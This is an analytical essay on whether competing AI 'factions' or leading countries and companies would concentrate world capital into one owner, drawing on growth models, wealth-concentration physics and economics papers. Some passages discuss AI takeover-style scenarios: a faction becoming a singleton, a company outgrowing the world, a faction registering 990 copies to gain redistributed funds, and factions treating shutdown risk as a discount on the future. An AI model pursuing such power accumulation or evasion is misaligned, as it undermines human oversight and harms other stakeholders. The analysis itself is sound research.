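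The claim that giants are too large to buy rests on arithmetic. A faction with 40 percent of the world's capital buying one with 30 percent would have to hand over most of what it owned or pay with shares in itself. If it paid entirely in shares at fair value, the sellers would own about 43 percent of the combined group. A competition authority might block the deal anyway. The claim that giants are too useful to exclude is weaker, because it holds only while nobody else can make what they sell. As a leader comes to depend more on one supplier, it also has more reason to find an alternative.

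Hanson recommends that rival groups coexist by buying shares in each other, so that everyone gains when one does well. In the board game *Imperial*, for example, the players are bankers who lend to countries at war, and a player who feels threatened by a country may buy control of it instead of fighting. If three giants bought shares in each other until each owned a third of all three, none would gain money by beating the others. Their owners might still want different things, but competition for money would no longer keep them separate.

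A lasting oligopoly also needs some way to replace members that fail. If one of five members failed every 50 years and no newcomer grew large enough to take its place, only one would be left after 200 years, even if it had never grown faster than the others or bought a rival.

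## Whether a larger economy outgrows smaller ones

An oligopoly can last only if its members grow at about the same rate. Growth by itself, however fast, doesn't concentrate capital. If every faction's capital grows at 10 percent a year, a faction that owns 40 percent of the total will still own 40 percent after a century, although every faction will be almost 14,000 times richer.

A small difference in growth rates, if it lasts, eventually gives the faster-growing faction nearly all the capital. Suppose two factions start with equal capital and grow at 12 and 10 percent a year. The ratio of their capital doubles about every 38 years, so the faster one has 86 percent of the combined total after a century and 99 percent after about 255 years. If its advantage lasted only ten years, its share would rise from 50 percent to 54.5 percent and stay there.

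This arithmetic does not imply that the larger faction grows faster. Anyone who predicts consolidation needs to explain why size itself would raise the rate of growth.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson offers such a reason in his August 2025 paper for Forethought, which deals mainly with countries. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both keep growing at the same rate, that ratio won't change. Davidson thinks AGI would end this pattern once machines could do physical as well as mental work. An economy could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce the output needed to make still more.

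That loop alone gives only steady growth. If machines do all the work and each always takes a year to build its own replacement and one spare, a large stock and a small one both double every year. For growth to accelerate, technology must also improve faster as the economy expands, perhaps because a larger economy can run more AI researchers. Davidson expects the new loop to combine with older ones like this feedback between growth and technology, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

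He illustrates accelerating growth with a hyperbolic equation, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, k is 1/6000, and they neither trade nor copy each other.

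| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1% | 0.7% | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 10% | 1.7% | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 100% | 2% | 98% |

The follower is always 50 years behind. The leader has an output of 60 in year 0 and 100 in year 40, and the follower reaches those levels in years 50 and 90. The same delay produces a much larger difference in size when growth is fast than when it is slow. Davidson gives a similar example. An economy that is 50 percent larger than its rival and growing at 3 percent a year is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

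The equation can't hold forever, since it gives the leader infinite output in year 100, so the outcome depends on how the acceleration ends. If both economies settle at the same growth rate, the leader keeps whatever multiple of the follower's output it has when the follower reaches that rate. But if physical limits put the same ceiling on both economies' output, they become equal again once the follower reaches it.

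### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument, beginning with trade. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, those countries, which produce the other 75 percent, could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. With a majority, it could stop trading and still pull ahead, so it could turn down any deal that would make it lose the lead.

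The outcome depends heavily on whether the smaller economies grow separately or together. Suppose a giant has 40 percent of output and two rivals have 30 percent each. If all three grow separately, the giant has 75 percent by year 140. If the two rivals trade and share ideas so freely that they grow as one, they match the economy with 60 percent of output in the table, and the giant's share falls to 2 percent by year 99.

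Davidson thinks one country could plausibly reach half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise from 25 to 73 percent, and the same gain would take China from 20 to 67 percent. But Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far below half. Davidson adds that the United States and its allies together already produce most of the world's output, though the shares he lists add up to only 50.5 percent, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left.

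He doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could raise its share to half through bargaining. Without trade its share would fall toward zero, so it lacks the leverage to demand terms that shrink everyone else's share.

The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs, with chips the hardest case. Davidson isn't convinced, because very fast growth would soon make up the output lost when trade ended. The hyperbolic equation supports this. An economy that lost two-thirds of its output at the start of the table would need 200 years to recover, but one that lost the same fraction at an output of 6,000 would need only two. Even if a sudden end to trade cut output everywhere to a third of its former level, as Davidson imagines, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a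 trade deal that kept it ahead.

His assumption that everyone suffers equally is more doubtful. If a leader with 60 percent of output lost two-thirds of it while the others lost only half of theirs, each side would be left with 20 percent of the original total, and the leader would no longer have a majority. A leader therefore has to consider both the size of its economy and who makes the parts that are hardest to replace.

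### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the third objection, technological diffusion, fairly convincing. Countries behind the frontier can copy technology that the leading country had to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing methods. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy, or take a robot apart to learn how it works.

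A leading country could refuse to sell its best technology, but its companies would want to sell it. An American firm that sells an AI service to a German manufacturer keeps the profit. The sale also helps Germany learn to make the technology itself, which lowers America's future share of world output, but the firm doesn't bear that loss. Davidson expects very large profits from such sales, because AI labour is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and human physical labour, and most of those are outside the United States. American AIs would direct German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too.

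He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to leave authoritarian countries behind. A small group that seized power in a coup and ran the economy through obedient AIs might make the same effort.

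Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in the comments on the paper. He argued that copying happens at human speed. If AI made the leader's economy progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to dissect a new product, work out how to make it and refit their factories. By then the product would be obsolete. Like Bostrom, he expected AI workers to leak fewer secrets.

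Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which reasons from historical cases. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* includes his explanation that nobody came to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. In an AI takeoff, by contrast, one company could hoard the important ideas, and its rivals might have only a few years or months to get them.

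Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well. Copiers have a finished product to study, so he saw no reason why AI should help them less than it helped inventors. But Kokotajlo was assuming that followers would have no comparable AI for some months, while Davidson was assuming that they could buy the leader's AI or use a slightly older system. Davidson then conceded that during very rapid AI progress, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. A follower that had to rely on the older AI, he said, might well copy too slowly to catch up.

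Much of this dispute depends on how many times the leader's economy doubles before a follower can copy it. Suppose two economies grow along the same path, with the follower six months behind. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is 1.4 times as large as the follower's and produces 59 percent of their combined output. If output doubles every three months, the leader's economy is four times as large and produces 80 percent. If output doubles every month, the leader's economy is 64 times as large and produces 98 percent.

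Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models how a fixed delay in automation affects a country's income when growth speeds up and then levels off. In his central case, automation raises growth from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years, and poorer countries get the same boost ten years later. The delay leaves a poorer country with about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had. The gap widens until year 25, when the late adopter gets the full boost, and then stays the same because nothing in the model closes it. The 18 percent comes from another theoretical model. The ten-year delay has better evidence behind it, since studies of recent technologies found that they reached poorer countries six to eight years late and that their use spread more slowly after that. If two AI factions were six months apart on this path, the leader would end up only about 8 percent larger.

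Copying can also be partial. Suppose each economy's growth rate depends on its own output plus a fraction of its rival's, where the fraction represents how much of the rival's progress it can use. The table shows the results when the two economies again start at 60 and 40.

| Fraction of a rival's progress that each can use | Leader's share when world output has grown sevenfold | Growth in world output before the leader has 90% |
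|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 11-fold |
| Half | 68% | 455-fold |
| Three-quarters | 63% | about 830,000-fold |
| All | 60% | never |

The leader still pulls away unless all progress spreads, but if three-quarters of it spreads, pulling away would take about 20 doublings of world output. By then, growth might well have stopped for other reasons. Followers therefore need to copy most of the leader's progress quickly, but not all of it.

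Sytsma studied the same contest with a larger model of two blocs. The gap between them depends on the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Copying shrinks the gap in quality, but wide use gives the leader experience that improves its models, and better models are used more widely. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if the product of the strengths of these two feedbacks exceeds the product of the rates at which the quality and usage gaps would otherwise close. For example, if both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year and the feedbacks are equally strong, the lead grows when each feedback is above 0.2.

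Sytsma ran this model 4,000 times with random settings. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, and in about half, the leader's income passed 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These proportions aren't estimates of the real odds. One setting determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks through copying or reinforces itself because better AI builds better AI. Sytsma let it vary from −0.30 to +0.50, so about five runs in eight had a positive value, which assumes a self-reinforcing lead from the outset. By my calculation, a hundredfold gap appeared in about 78 percent of those runs and about 5 percent of the others.

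Only 82 runs produced a hundredfold gap without self-improving AI, but they are the most relevant to competition for money. In 80 of them, the leader spent its profits on hardware, used the hardware to run more AI, learned from running it, and earned still higher profits. However, the model leaves out alliances and assumes that copying doesn't get easier for followers as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, some of the unlimited leads would become very large but finite.

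### A majority that could split again

Davidson's fourth objection is that excluding one group sets a precedent for excluding others. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and 14 of the 26 could do it again. People who saw this coming might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Barnett's argument that AIs would oppose expropriation relies on similar foresight.

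Davidson doesn't think fear of the precedent would always be enough. Some groups would take the risk, as people who stage coups do, and AI might help their members make binding promises not to split again. He puts more weight on two other answers. A bloc united by an ideology such as democracy may later have nothing equally strong to divide it, and a single country has a government that can stop half its economy from breaking away.

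Overall, he considers the argument from accelerating growth "pretty strong", especially for a trading bloc. He remains unsure whether copying would keep the leader below 90 percent of world output.

### Unclaimed resources

A country could also increase its share by taking things that nobody owns yet. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest unclaimed resources are in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so using all of it could multiply output a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, if raw materials didn't run short.

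If every country claimed space in proportion to its output, no country's share would change. The leader would gain only if early arrivals could take more than their share, and Davidson leaves that question open. He is more confident that space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output because its technology is ahead. When it reaches the limits of what technology can do, the others catch up. But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, the others will have equally good technology but only a tenth of the solar system's resources to use it on.

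For factions that compete with money, the outcome depends largely on how the law assigns first ownership of outer space. If an authority auctions space in many small lots, a faction with 60 percent of the money can expect to buy about 60 percent of them. If the law gives space to whoever arrives first, the faction with the best spacecraft wins, and the others' money helps only if someone will sell them equally good spacecraft. Davidson thought anyone with enough money could buy the necessary technology. Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best machines and sell the second best, since it would want the stars for itself.

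### One company against the rest of the world

Davidson's last case is a single company, which is the closest of his cases to an AI faction. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might gain that monopoly by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, either because investors preferred it or because its software used the chips better. He also mentions sabotage, which falls outside peaceful competition. A company with this monopoly would control nearly all of the world's mental labour, since AI would by then do far more thinking than people.

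The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output of $100 trillion. Even spending $1 trillion a year wouldn't buy enough, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson generously supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of them and then has nine months before a rival's AI catches up. If the machines double every month, it ends with $512 trillion worth.

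The deadline matters because once other companies had equally good AI, they would use their larger stock of factories to build more machines in the next round. They would learn more from building them and improve their designs faster, so the company could no longer overtake them.

Davidson originally bet against monthly doubling. He expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI arrived, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added a note that he had looked at the wrong moment, because the company needs fast-doubling machines only by the end of a software intelligence explosion, when AI improves its own software faster and faster. By then it would have much better AI and more experience experimenting with robots. This made the scenario more plausible to him, but in the comments he said he would still bet against it. The version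 he then found most plausible has a six-month lead, $250 billion of machines, and a doubling time that starts at a month and gets shorter. To pass $400 trillion in those six months, the machines would have to double about every 17 days on average.

The $400 trillion target may be too high. Kokotajlo measured capital by its usefulness for future growth, and by that standard many existing buildings and factories would be worth little compared with machines that can copy themselves. But the calculation may also understate the difficulty, because it assumes that the rest of the world builds nothing in the meantime and that no government intervenes.

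### From countries to factions

A faction could keep its methods secret more easily than a country can. Competing American firms each have a reason to sell to Germany, but a faction with one set of goals can turn down any sale that would help its rivals catch up. It also has less reason to worry that half of its members will break away and outgrow the rest. A coalition of factions would have both problems.

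Hanson pointed out, though, that secrecy costs a faction revenue. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could still earn revenue by selling drugs, films and software while keeping its industrial technology to itself.

Needing a majority is a much greater obstacle for a faction than for a large country. The United States already has a quarter of world output and would have to double its share, while Davidson's company starts with $1 trillion of machines, about a quarter of 1 percent of the world's physical capital. Depending on outsiders is also harder for a faction, because a large country at least has its own mines, power stations and workers. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML or pay ASML's suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson replied that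 rebuilding such a business would take many months even with better AI.

I think the strongest objection to applying the hyperbolic equation to factions is that it describes an economy that grows on its own resources and ideas, while factions that compete with money buy electricity, chips and robots in the same markets. If better robots are for sale to everyone, a small owner's capital can grow as fast as a large owner's, in which case their shares stay fixed even while the world economy grows explosively. A faction's size speeds up its growth only to the extent that the faction improves technology it can keep to itself.

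A useful test would therefore compare the returns on capital of large and small AI-run businesses that can all buy the same technology. If the larger businesses don't earn higher returns, accelerating growth is no reason to expect consolidation. If they do, and the gap widens as they grow, Davidson's argument does apply to factions.

The outcome also depends on how long followers take to copy the leader, compared with how long the leader's physical capital takes to double. For software, a rough measure of the copying time is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading models. If output doubles every 30 years, a six-month lead makes the leader only about 1 percent larger. If robot factories began to double every month or two while rivals still needed six months to copy them, the leader could be 8 to 64 times as large as its nearest follower, and a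 company might outgrow the rest of the world before anyone caught up.

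## Whether luck, patience and skill concentrate capital over time

If every faction can buy the same machines and a faction's size doesn't affect its average rate of return, neither accelerating growth nor economies of scale favours the leader. One faction can still end up with all the capital because it is luckier, spends less of what it earns, or makes better forecasts. Economists have proved results about all three, mostly by assuming that families live forever, which is unrealistic for people but reasonable for AI systems.

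### Fair bets that end with one winner

The simplest model of luck is the yard-sale model, which *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) traces to a 2002 proposal by Chakraborti. Traders meet in pairs, and a fair coin decides which of them wins a fixed fraction of the poorer trader's wealth from the other. Although all traders have the same odds, one ends up with almost everything.

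If two factions start with $50 billion each and every trade stakes 20 percent of the poorer one's money, the loser of the first trade falls to $40 billion and the next stake is $8 billion. Winning that trade would bring it back only to $48 billion. Eight losses in a row would take it from $50 billion to $8.4 billion, and eight wins in a row would then bring it back only to $36 billion. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) describes the two-trader case as a random walk whose steps shrink as either trader nears zero, which makes recovery slow.

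The poorer faction's expected wealth stays the same after every trade, because a small chance of a huge fortune balances a growing likelihood of ruin. A faction's chance of ending up with nearly all the capital therefore equals its starting share, so a faction that starts with 30 percent has a 30 percent chance.

The result depends on how the traders set the stake. If the stake were a fraction of the loser's wealth, a rich trader would risk more than it could win from a poor one, and would do better not to trade. Under the yard-sale rule, the stake is a fraction of the poorer trader's wealth, so both risk the same amount. *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014) points out that rich and poor traders then have no strategic reason to avoid each other.

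Who trades with whom also matters. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites a result by Börgers and Greengard for traders who deal only with their neighbours in a network. In a broad class of these models, wealth ends up with several traders instead of one, and no two of them are neighbours. Factions that each dominated a separate region or industry might therefore all stay rich, as long as they didn't trade with each other.

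Real trade differs from a coin toss because both sides usually gain, and few companies stake a fifth of their wealth on one deal. When two factions trade with a stake of 1 percent, one that is already much poorer than the other typically needs about 14,000 trades to lose half its wealth. With a stake of 0.1 percent, it needs about 1.4 million. A human firm would take a very long time to make that many trades, but AI systems trading once a second would make them in 16 days.

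### Random returns on investment

Fernholz and Fernholz (2014), in *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, get a similar result from investment instead of trade. The households in their model live forever, have the same patience and ability, and earn the same wage. Each can invest in a safe asset or in a risky asset of its own, such as a family business, whose risk it cannot insure or share. Every household's total wealth, including the present value of its future wages, therefore grows at the same expected rate, but with its own random fluctuations.

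These ups and downs accumulate. If a faction's capital has a volatility of 30 percent a year (the standard deviation of its yearly return), the standard deviation of the logarithm of its wealth after 100 years is 0.3 × √100, or 3. Two factions one standard deviation apart then differ in wealth by a factor of e³, or about 20. For two factions that start with equal capital and have unrelated returns, the table shows the richer one's median share of their combined capital.

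| Yearly volatility | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 62% | 82% |
| 10% | 57% | 72% | 95% |
| 30% | 71% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Fernholz and Fernholz prove that the richest household's share of all wealth, averaged over time, approaches 100 percent. Another household always overtakes the richest one eventually, though each lead may last longer than the one before. In a simulation with a million households and 20 percent volatility, one household held practically all the wealth after a little over 1,000 years and lost that position within a few hundred more. Among AI factions, the first to gain such a lead could keep it permanently if it used its wealth to make itself a singleton.

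How fast wealth concentrates depends only on the volatility of returns, not on their average, and doubling the volatility makes wealth concentrate four times as fast. With 5 percent volatility, the richest 1 percent of households still owned less than a quarter of all wealth after 1,000 years. With 10 percent, they owned about half after 500 years, and with 20 percent, they owned more than a third within a century.

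*Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth* (Fargione, Lehman and Polasky, 2011) uses a similar model of business owners, in which wealth concentrates whether the economy is growing, stagnant or shrinking. In one simulation, the richest 1 percent's share of all wealth rose from 40 percent to 90 percent in a century. The paper gives the variance of returns in that simulation as 0.3, but the results fit a standard deviation of 0.3, the same 30 percent volatility as in the table. Dividing estates between two heirs barely slowed the concentration of wealth. Wealth concentrated faster when owners who had done well were more likely to do well again.

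All these timescales hold only if businesses rise and fall at today's speed. If AI-run businesses rose and fell ten times as fast, so that their value typically changed by 30 percent every five weeks, a century's worth of divergence would take ten years.

### Diversification and redistribution

Factions can avoid most of this divergence by spreading their money. A faction that divided its capital equally among 100 unrelated businesses would cut its volatility from 30 percent to 3 percent. After a century, factions one standard deviation apart would differ in wealth by a factor of only 1.35. If all factions held the same worldwide portfolio, luck wouldn't make any of them richer relative to the others. Hanson's proposal for rivals to buy shares in each other would bring them closer to that.

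But if only large factions can diversify, they gain another advantage. An investor who loses 30 percent and then gains 30 percent is down 9 percent, so volatile capital typically grows more slowly than steady capital with the same average return. At an average return of 10 percent, typical growth is 5.5 percent a year with 30 percent volatility, and almost 10 percent with 3 percent volatility. After 50 years, a faction with the steadier holdings would typically be about nine times as rich as one that started with the same amount in the more volatile holdings. An open stock market removes this advantage, because even a tiny faction can buy into a hundred businesses.

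Factions must also want to diversify. In Fernholz and Fernholz's model, households that are half as averse to risk take twice as much of it. An AI of the kind Bostrom imagines, which values its second trillion as much as its first, would accept enormous gambles for a slightly higher average return. Most such factions would ruin themselves, and a few would become gigantic.

The other remedy is redistribution, which Fernholz and Fernholz define as anything that makes the rich grow more slowly, in proportion, than the poor. If an authority taxes all capital at 2 percent a year and divides the proceeds equally among ten factions, a faction with 60 percent of the capital loses a net 1.7 percent of what it owns each year. A faction with 1 percent gets back ten times what it paid, which increases its capital by 18 percent, so small factions can't shrink to nothing under such a rule.

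When something pulls large fortunes back toward the average, wealth settles into a stable distribution, though often a very unequal one. *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz, 2016) finds that two forces alone determine how unequal it is: exposure to individual investment risk, which pushes fortunes apart, and the tendency of large fortunes to fall back toward the average, which pulls them together. *The wealth distribution in Bewley economies with capital income risk* (Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu, 2015) proves that an economy with risky investments can have a stable distribution with a "fat tail", meaning that very large fortunes are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. These results are compatible with the claim that luck alone concentrates everything, because they describe economies where something pulls fortunes back together. Applying them to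 AI factions would require identifying what would do this.

### Patience

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey imagined families that live forever and differ in how heavily they discount the future. A family with a discount rate of 3 percent gives 3 percent less weight to a pleasure for every year it has to wait. If the interest rate is higher than a family's discount rate, the family saves and its spending rises. If the interest rate is lower, the family runs down its capital and borrows what it can. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

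Frank Ramsey used "bliss" to mean the greatest satisfaction possible, and he assumed a family could reach it with a finite income. Several thrifty families could therefore all reach bliss. A faction that wants as many paperclips as possible would never be fully satisfied, whatever its income.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, sharpened the conclusion by assuming that households cannot borrow. Mitra and Sorger (2013) recount in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that he proved the economy has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. This happens because the patient household's saving makes capital more plentiful, which lowers its return. Once the return has fallen to 1 percent, a household with a discount rate of 1 percent is content to keep its capital, but one with a discount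 rate of 3 percent would rather spend its own.

Becker's proof did not show whether an economy would ever reach the state where the most patient household owns all the capital. In versions of the model where households decide once per period, later researchers found economies that cycle or behave chaotically, and even one where the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger treated time as continuous, as Ramsey had, and proved that the most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onward.

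Borrowing makes things worse for the impatient. Bewley proved in 1982 that if households can borrow freely against future income, all but the most patient end up consuming nothing. An AI faction in that position would still run its machines, but everything the machines earned would go to its creditors.

With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, a faction that lives off its capital spends a share of it each year equal to its discount rate. If capital earns 5 percent, a more patient faction with a discount rate of 1 percent grows at 4 percent a year, and one with a discount rate of 3 percent grows at 2 percent. The ratio of the patient faction's capital to the other's rises by about 2 percent a year, or about 55-fold in 200 years, and the ratio of their spending rises at the same rate. If the patient faction began with only 1 percent of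 their combined capital, it would own half after about 230 years. Differences in patience therefore favour a single eventual owner, which need not be the faction that leads today.

The interest rate cancels out of this ratio, so rapid growth doesn't make the patient faction pull ahead sooner. If returns rose from 5 to 100 percent a year, it would still gain only two percentage points a year on the other faction. In an economy where fortunes changed within weeks, luck would matter far more than small differences in patience.

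A faction's patience also depends on its risk of being shut down. If it thinks there is a 2 percent chance each year that a government will do this, it has reason to add two percentage points to its discount rate. Large factions may be safer, in which case they will act more patiently, and size will be an advantage after all. Human ownership can also slow a faction's growth. A company that pays out 3 percent of its capital each year for its shareholders to live on will lose ground to a faction of unowned AIs that pays out nothing.

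### Skill at forecasting

Economists have long argued that traders with accurate beliefs should take money from traders with inaccurate ones until only the accurate traders matter. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show when this is true. They start with complete markets, where people can buy contracts that pay out in whichever future circumstance they choose. In these markets, people's patience and beliefs entirely determine who keeps a share of consumption in the long run, regardless of their attitudes to risk.

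Suppose two equally patient factions with logarithmic utility bet every year on whether a harvest will be good. The true chance is 60 percent. Faction A knows this, but faction B thinks it is 50 percent, so A buys contracts from B that pay after a good harvest. After each good harvest, A's wealth relative to B's rises by 20 percent, and after each bad one it falls by 20 percent. A typical decade has six good harvests and four bad ones, which multiplies the ratio by 1.22. After 200 years, the ratio will typically have grown about 56-fold.

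B's error therefore costs it almost exactly as much as a discount rate two points higher would. But gains and losses from accuracy accumulate with each bet, rather than with each year as those from patience do. If the factions made 200 independent bets a day instead of one a year, A would typically make its 56-fold gain in a day. Differences in accuracy would therefore matter much more among AI systems that trade quickly than among human investors, provided that the worse forecaster kept taking the other side.

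A faction that misjudges the odds at first might not keep doing so, because it could learn. Blume and Easley find that, other things equal, wealth moves to people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence) and who gave the truth some chance at the start. Among them, wealth moves to those who began with fewer possibilities to sort through. Two factions may both end up knowing the odds, but the one that had more to learn will have lost money while learning.

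These conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, if nobody sells insurance against a financial crash, factions may only be able to choose how much to save. An accurate faction saves enough to grow at 3 percent a year. Another faction wrongly expects a crash, saves more as a precaution, and grows at 4 percent. After a century, the mistaken faction's wealth has grown about 2.7-fold relative to the accurate one's. If crash insurance had been available, the mistaken faction would have overpaid for it every year and lost its advantage.

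Complete markets let factions insure against bad luck, but they also let the better forecaster take the worse one's capital. Without those markets, the worse forecaster is safer, but everyone is exposed to luck. Market reform is therefore an awkward defence against consolidation. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) considers borrowing limits and trading costs for economies where people disagree about the odds. Either would stop a faction from betting all its future wealth on a mistaken forecast.

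### Returns that rise with wealth

So far, we have assumed that a faction's patience and skill don't depend on its size. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) doubt that this would last. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they warn of a feedback loop in which rich people and companies buy more capable AI agents, use them to get better deals, and spend the gains on still better agents. They cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better terms for their users. They also expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do, so small advantages in each deal would add up to a large one over a year.

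How far this loop concentrates capital depends on what the best agents cost. Suppose the best agent on the market costs $5 million a year more than an ordinary one and adds one percentage point to its owner's return. Every faction with more than $500 million will buy it, so all the large factions will have the same agent. Their wealth then gives them an advantage over small factions but not over each other.

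A single winner would need an advantage that keeps growing with size. If every doubling of a faction's capital added a percentage point to its annual return, a faction twice as rich as its rival would be 4 times as rich after 48 years, 16 times after 96, and 256 times after 144. As with better robots, this advantage would last only if the largest factions kept the best agents to themselves.

Physicists have added a similar advantage to the yard-sale model by weighting the coin in favour of the richer trader. In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015), the weighting grows smoothly with the gap in wealth, and one trader can hold a large fraction of the wealth while the others keep an ordinary spread of smaller fortunes. Earlier studies gave the richer trader a fixed advantage however small the gap, and found that one trader took everything. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails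 Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* puts the tipping point into oligarchy where the richer trader's advantage equals the rate of redistribution, so a tax can prevent an oligarch if it keeps pace with that advantage.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend at auctions for shared resources such as computing power. They admit that better agents might bid better. A faction could also collect more than its share by posing as many factions. If nine of ten factions registered once each and the other registered 990 copies of itself, it would collect 99 percent of the currency. A tax that paid equal rebates would have the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring proof that each account belongs to a unique human, but this doesn't help to count factions of AIs.

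### AIs that do not age and learned the same things

Much of the breakup of human fortunes happens when their owners die. Fernholz and Fernholz show that inheritance can redistribute wealth, but only if rich families pass on a smaller proportion of their wealth than poor ones do. In Fargione and colleagues' model, a tax on the largest inherited fortunes stopped wealth from concentrating. The tax applied to only the top 0.1 percent of the population and was due when an owner died, at about age 80. A faction of AIs has no natural lifespan, because it can replace an obsolete model with a newer one that has the same goals and hand over all its capital. To stop concentration among such factions, a government would have to tax large fortunes on a schedule, while their owners were still active and able to resist.

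Similar training works against concentration. If ten factions use the same model, they may make the same forecasts and have nothing to bet on. If they are also equally patient, none will outsave the others. Mitra and Sorger's theorem assumes that one household is more patient than all the rest, so it doesn't apply to equally patient factions. Equal factions with identical portfolios would keep their shares of capital indefinitely.

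Equal accuracy keeps shares of wealth stable less reliably than equal patience does, because equally good forecasters keep equal shares only if they make the same errors. Blume and Easley showed in a later paper that the conditions earlier work had found necessary for a trader's long-run survival aren't sufficient. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but one faction thinks heads has a 60 percent chance and another thinks 40 percent. They are equally wrong, so neither gains on average. But each toss multiplies or divides the ratio of their wealth by 1.5, and after 100 tosses, luck of one standard deviation changes that ratio by a factor of 58.

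Factions that start with the same model may not stay alike for long. If one runs hospitals and another runs mines, each will learn things the other doesn't know. Their owners may also want different amounts paid out. If the factions all keep the same blind spots, they will all lose money to anyone without them, and a single outsider with a different model could gain on the whole group. Of the differences in this section, luck seems the most likely to persist, because factions with identical models can still own different mines.

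### A simulated town of 100 agents

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, September 2026) describes language models running an economy for months of simulated time. The simulation placed 100 agents in a copy of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and paid each other, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The researchers accounted for every rupee in 91 runs.

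The agents' order of wealth changed more in longer runs. The correlation between their order at the start and end of a run was 0.964 after 2 weeks, 0.832 after 12 and 0.752 after 26, where 1 would mean that no agent changed place. In the 26-week run, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single owner, fell from 0.674 to 0.643, with nearly all of the fall in the first ten weeks. The richest tenth ended that run with 51 percent of the agents' wealth, compared with 58 percent in the two-week runs.

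The agents spent very little of a windfall. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7 percent of it about 13 simulated days later. By two estimates, they spent 3 to 4 percent of the money, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent. Ramsey would have called all of them thrifty. But thrift makes a faction richer only if its savings earn a return, and the study describes no way for agents to lend money or buy a business.

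The reported fall in inequality also leaves out money held by the town's businesses. When the researchers raised the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold but wages stayed about the same, so workers' share of revenue dropped from 90 to 20 percent. The rest stayed in business accounts, which are separate from the agents' wallets and bank balances. Inequality might have risen if the study had counted those accounts as part of their owners' wealth.

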